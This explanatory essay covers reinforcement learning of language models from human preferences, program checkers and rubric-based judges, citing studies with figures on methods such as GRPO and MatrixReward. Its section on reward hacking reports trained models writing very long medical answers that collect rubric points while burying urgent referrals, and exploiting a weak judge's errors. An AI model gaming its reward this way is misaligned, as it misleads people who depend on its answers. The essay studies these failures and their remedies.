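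Defenders of rubrics reply that experts disagree too, and that small, concrete criteria keep disagreement low. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which covers financial reports, provides good evidence for this. Judge models agreed with analysts on 84.8% of verdicts on average, while two analysts agreed with each other on 81.1%. But concrete criteria suit facts better than qualities such as coherence. If an evaluator removes every criterion that needs judgement, the scores will be consistent, but the answer that advised the shopkeeper both to advertise the shuttle and to shut the shop will still get full marks.

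Rewriting a vague criterion doesn't necessarily help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested a procedure that clarifies rubrics without human marks. Judge models then agreed more with each other, but no more with people. People still need to mark some answers with the rewritten criterion, because several judge models can interpret it in the same way without matching what its author meant.

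## What can a learner be trained on besides example outputs?

Developers can use comparisons, checkers and rubrics to train models as well as to score finished ones. The learner writes its own outputs, a person or a program judges them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, and the score for each output is called the reward.

Suppose a learner answers the shopkeeper's question about Mill Bridge three times. Answer A suggests displaying the shuttle times, B suggests starting deliveries, and C gives the wrong length for the closure. The rubric gives A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns each reward into an advantage:

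advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

A and B each get an advantage of about 0.58, and C gets −1.15. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

If answer A had been a demonstration, maximum likelihood would have given B no credit. Rewards give B the same credit as A, even though B resembles no demonstration, and they also teach the learner that C is a bad answer.

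### Preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. For example, few people could steer a robot that has many joints and a body unlike their own. Judging everything such an agent does would take too long, because it may need thousands of hours of practice. The team therefore trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements. Three processes ran at the same time:

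1. The agent acted, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one or called a tie.
3. Supervised learning adjusted the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model predicts the choice between two clips with the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

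where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the clips. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale from Elo's. If R₁ is larger by 1, the predicted probability is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the prediction never goes above 95%.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Agents learned most of a set of simulated robot tasks and Atari games from at most five hours of this feedback, without seeing the real scores. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

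*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same idea to language models. The researchers started from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of summaries, and trained the summariser to score highly on it. People preferred the summaries of a model trained only by imitation to the reference summaries 43% of the time, and those of a preference-trained model 61% of the time. A perfect imitation of the reference writers would be preferred half the time, so imitating them could not have produced the 61%.

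This doesn't show that comparisons are always a better use of money than demonstrations, because the researchers didn't test a set of high-quality demonstrations that cost as much to collect as the comparisons.

### Checkers

With a checker, the reward can be 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose a learner writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two reach the right final answer. The formula above gives those two an advantage of 1.62 each and the other six an advantage of −0.54 each. The two successful solutions can use different methods, including ones the author of the problem never considered.

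According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), reinforcement learning has improved language models most in mathematics and code, because programs can check final answers and run code. Formal proofs suit the method for the same reason. The method is harder to apply to the Mill Bridge summary, because a program could check that the output is one sentence, but not that it reports the closure instead of the date of the vote.

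A checker's mistakes also affect what the learner is likely to write. If a test suite requires a function name that the description never mentions, a correct patch with another name gets no reward, and training makes it less probable. Weak tests can reward wrong programs and make them more probable. Better results after training don't prove that the rewards were right. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training with spurious rewards still produced substantial gains.

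### Rubrics

Rubrics extend this training to tasks that no program can check. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. But if the judge gives all of a learner's answers the same score, every advantage is zero and the learner gets no information about which answer is best.

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers with each other on every criterion. For each request, a language model first reads four existing answers and their ranking, then writes three to five criteria. It is instructed to "make rubric applicable to alternative valid answers" and not to reward length by itself, so that the criteria don't copy accidental features of the four answers.

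The learner then writes eight answers to the request, which make 28 pairs. For each pair and criterion, a judge model picks the better answer or declares a tie. A tie counts as half a win, so an answer that wins four of its seven comparisons on a criterion, ties two and loses one has a win rate of 5/7. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the eight answers clearly and doesn't duplicate another criterion. The method combines this weight with the importance that the criterion's author gave it.

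To calculate the reward, Shen and colleagues imagine an answer with the highest win rate in the group on every criterion, and another with the lowest. If an answer's weighted win rates are at distance D₊ from the first and D₋ from the second, its reward is

D₋ / (D₊ + D₋)

An answer twice as far from the worst profile as from the best gets 2/3. The team trained Qwen3-8B this way on 2,560 requests and tested it on four benchmarks of open-ended work.

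| Method | Average score (0 to 100) | Judge calls per eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward, one call per criterion and pair | 63.0 | 112 |
| MatrixReward, one call per pair | 62.2 | 28 |
| Best other method that compares answers | 61.8 | 28 |
| Best standard method that scores answers separately | 56.1 | 8 |

Comparing the answers seems to account for most of the lead over separate scoring. When the team applied the same weights and distances to separately scored answers, the average was 57.9. The full version also used about 29 times as many judge tokens as the best standard method that scored answers separately.

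The same judge model supplied the rewards and scored the benchmarks, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's biases. The main results omit the untrained model, so they show which method did best but not how much any method helped. These experiments also don't test whether the instruction about alternative valid answers made a difference.

### A rubric or a reference answer?

Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, compared what a learner gains from a rubric and from a reference answer. They used one model as both student and teacher. The student answers a medical question without help. The teacher sees the question, the student's answer so far and some extra information, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets a signal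 at every token instead of one number for the whole answer.

The extra information was either a physician-written HealthBench rubric or a reference answer. The table compares these two versions with ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers and with GRPO on rubric scores. For the versions with a teacher, it gives the best of four training variants.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B |
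|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 26.9 | 14.1 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 13.6 | 25.1 | 18.9 |
| Teacher sees the reference answer | 17.2 | 27.4 | 13.4 |
| Rubric score as the reward | 19.3 | 26.8 | 11.6 |
| Teacher sees the rubric | 21.5 | 34.7 | 21.3 |

Even the weakest variant that gave the teacher a rubric did better than the rubric reward on all three models. But with Llama, fine-tuning on reference answers also did much better than the rubric reward, so whether rubrics are more useful than demonstrations depends partly on how training uses them.

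Bablani and colleagues explain the advantage of rubrics by measuring the probabilities the teacher assigns to different good answers. When the teacher was given the reference answer, it assigned that answer's tokens about 3.3 times the typical probability of tokens in other good answers. The reference answer's tokens were only about half as probable as those of the others when the teacher was given the rubric. A teacher given a reference answer therefore concentrates probability on one correct answer, which may be very different from anything the student would write.

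The advantage also depended on judging the student's own writing. When the 7B Qwen model trained on the teacher's answers instead, rubrics and reference answers gave almost the same results (15.4 and 15.6), both below the untrained model's.

The team trained and tested these models with HealthBench rubrics, but used different conversations for each. A learner that has picked up what these physicians usually ask for has an advantage on the test that may not carry over to patients. A second experiment partly addresses this by training on science rubrics from one collection and testing with another. The scores were 66.6% when the teacher was given a rubric, 64.2% when it was given a reference answer, and 57.6% with rubric rewards. But this test also measured how many criteria an answer covered. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a similar method that gave the teacher a rubric did not improve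 medical answers, though it had a smaller budget for generating them.

A model can also write its own rubrics. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) had a model read a passage and write a question and a reference answer from it. The same model then wrote up to 32 more answers without seeing the passage, wrote a rubric with access to the passage, and graded the answers. Having the passage makes grading easier than answering, so the model can catch some of its own mistakes.

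The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, unless their lengths differed by more than 100 words. Training used direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. This method makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training.

A pretrained Qwen model with seven billion parameters gained between 2 and 5 points on tests of health questions, creative writing and instruction following. A version already trained as an assistant gained between 1 and 4. A program checks the answers on IFEval, so a judge's preferences about rubrics can't explain the gains of 5 and 2 points there.

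Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on the reference answers. For the pretrained model, this did about as well as the rubric method on IFEval (37.5% against 36.7%), but it did worse in the other seven comparisons. The reference answers were weak demonstrations, however, because the same small model had written them.

### When rewards rise and answers get worse

A reward is always an incomplete measure of what people want. A learner trained hard enough on it may find outputs that earn the reward without being what people want, a problem called reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which training against a reward model eventually lowered the score from a more reliable reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports the same problem with summaries.

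In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical rubric criteria and scored its answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

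The trained model's answers were about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

Adding up points encourages such answers because small items can make up for a missing important one. Suppose an answer earns 5 points for sending the patient to hospital and 1 point for each of ten minor tips. An answer with every tip but no referral scores 10 out of 15, while one that only sends the patient to hospital scores 5.

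The researchers also measured this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it.

They then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. They also tried ProRubric, which gives each group a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care.

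| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers were hardly better, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, but even ProRubric left appropriateness well below its starting point. Its answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because a learner can make up for points missed in one group by earning points in another.

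Judge models produced all these scores, so clinicians might rate the answers differently. But two judges from different companies, given no rubric, also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In creative writing, however, both judges almost always preferred the model trained on rubrics.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal in their medical experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Three strong judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

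They attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. About 90% of the weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other undesirable content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the loss to how the points are combined. The grouping results support that explanation for part of the loss, since the wording of the criteria stayed the same. But most of the loss remained after grouping, so missing criteria may still matter.

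A weak judge adds another problem, because the learner can exploit its mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the medical rewards, three stronger judges checked the criteria it had newly marked as met at each stage. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a more accurate judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that made only one of two required points, or crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

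Several remedies change the reward so that a fixed weakness is harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the learner's errors. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that collecting new comparisons throughout training helped stop agents from exploiting the reward model. Another common precaution is to keep the learner close to its starting point, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* this restored appropriateness only when the constraint was strong enough to also stop the learning.

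### What demonstrations still do better

Rewards can reinforce a good output only after the learner has produced one. If a learner solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight of its attempts will fail about 92% of the time. Every advantage is then zero, so the learner learns nothing about the problem from that round. One demonstration gives it a complete solution to learn from. This is one reason to fine-tune on demonstrations before using rewards, as the summarisation researchers did.

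Demonstrations also convey format efficiently. For Ought's diagram task, a few pairs with Mermaid code would show a learner which language to use and how to lay out a diagram. A learner given only a verdict on each output might write many descriptions in ordinary English before producing a valid diagram by chance. Shen and colleagues gave their learner a separate reward for putting its final answer in the required format, since criteria about quality don't necessarily teach format.

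Good demonstrations can also contain answers that the learner would be unlikely to find by itself. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, fine-tuning on demonstrations from the same collection as the rubrics raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, while every rubric reward that improved coverage substantially lowered appropriateness. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations also raised the overall HealthBench score by 9.1 points, slightly more than ProRubric did. According to Bablani and colleagues, each demonstration in the collection is the best of six answers by GPT-5.1, a far stronger model than the learner.

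Imitating a stronger model can lower a learner's scores on other tests. Fine-tuning the larger Qwen3-8B on science demonstrations reduced its score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, from 42.9 to 31.0. Training the same model with a weighted sum of rubric criteria instead raised its score to 49.8.
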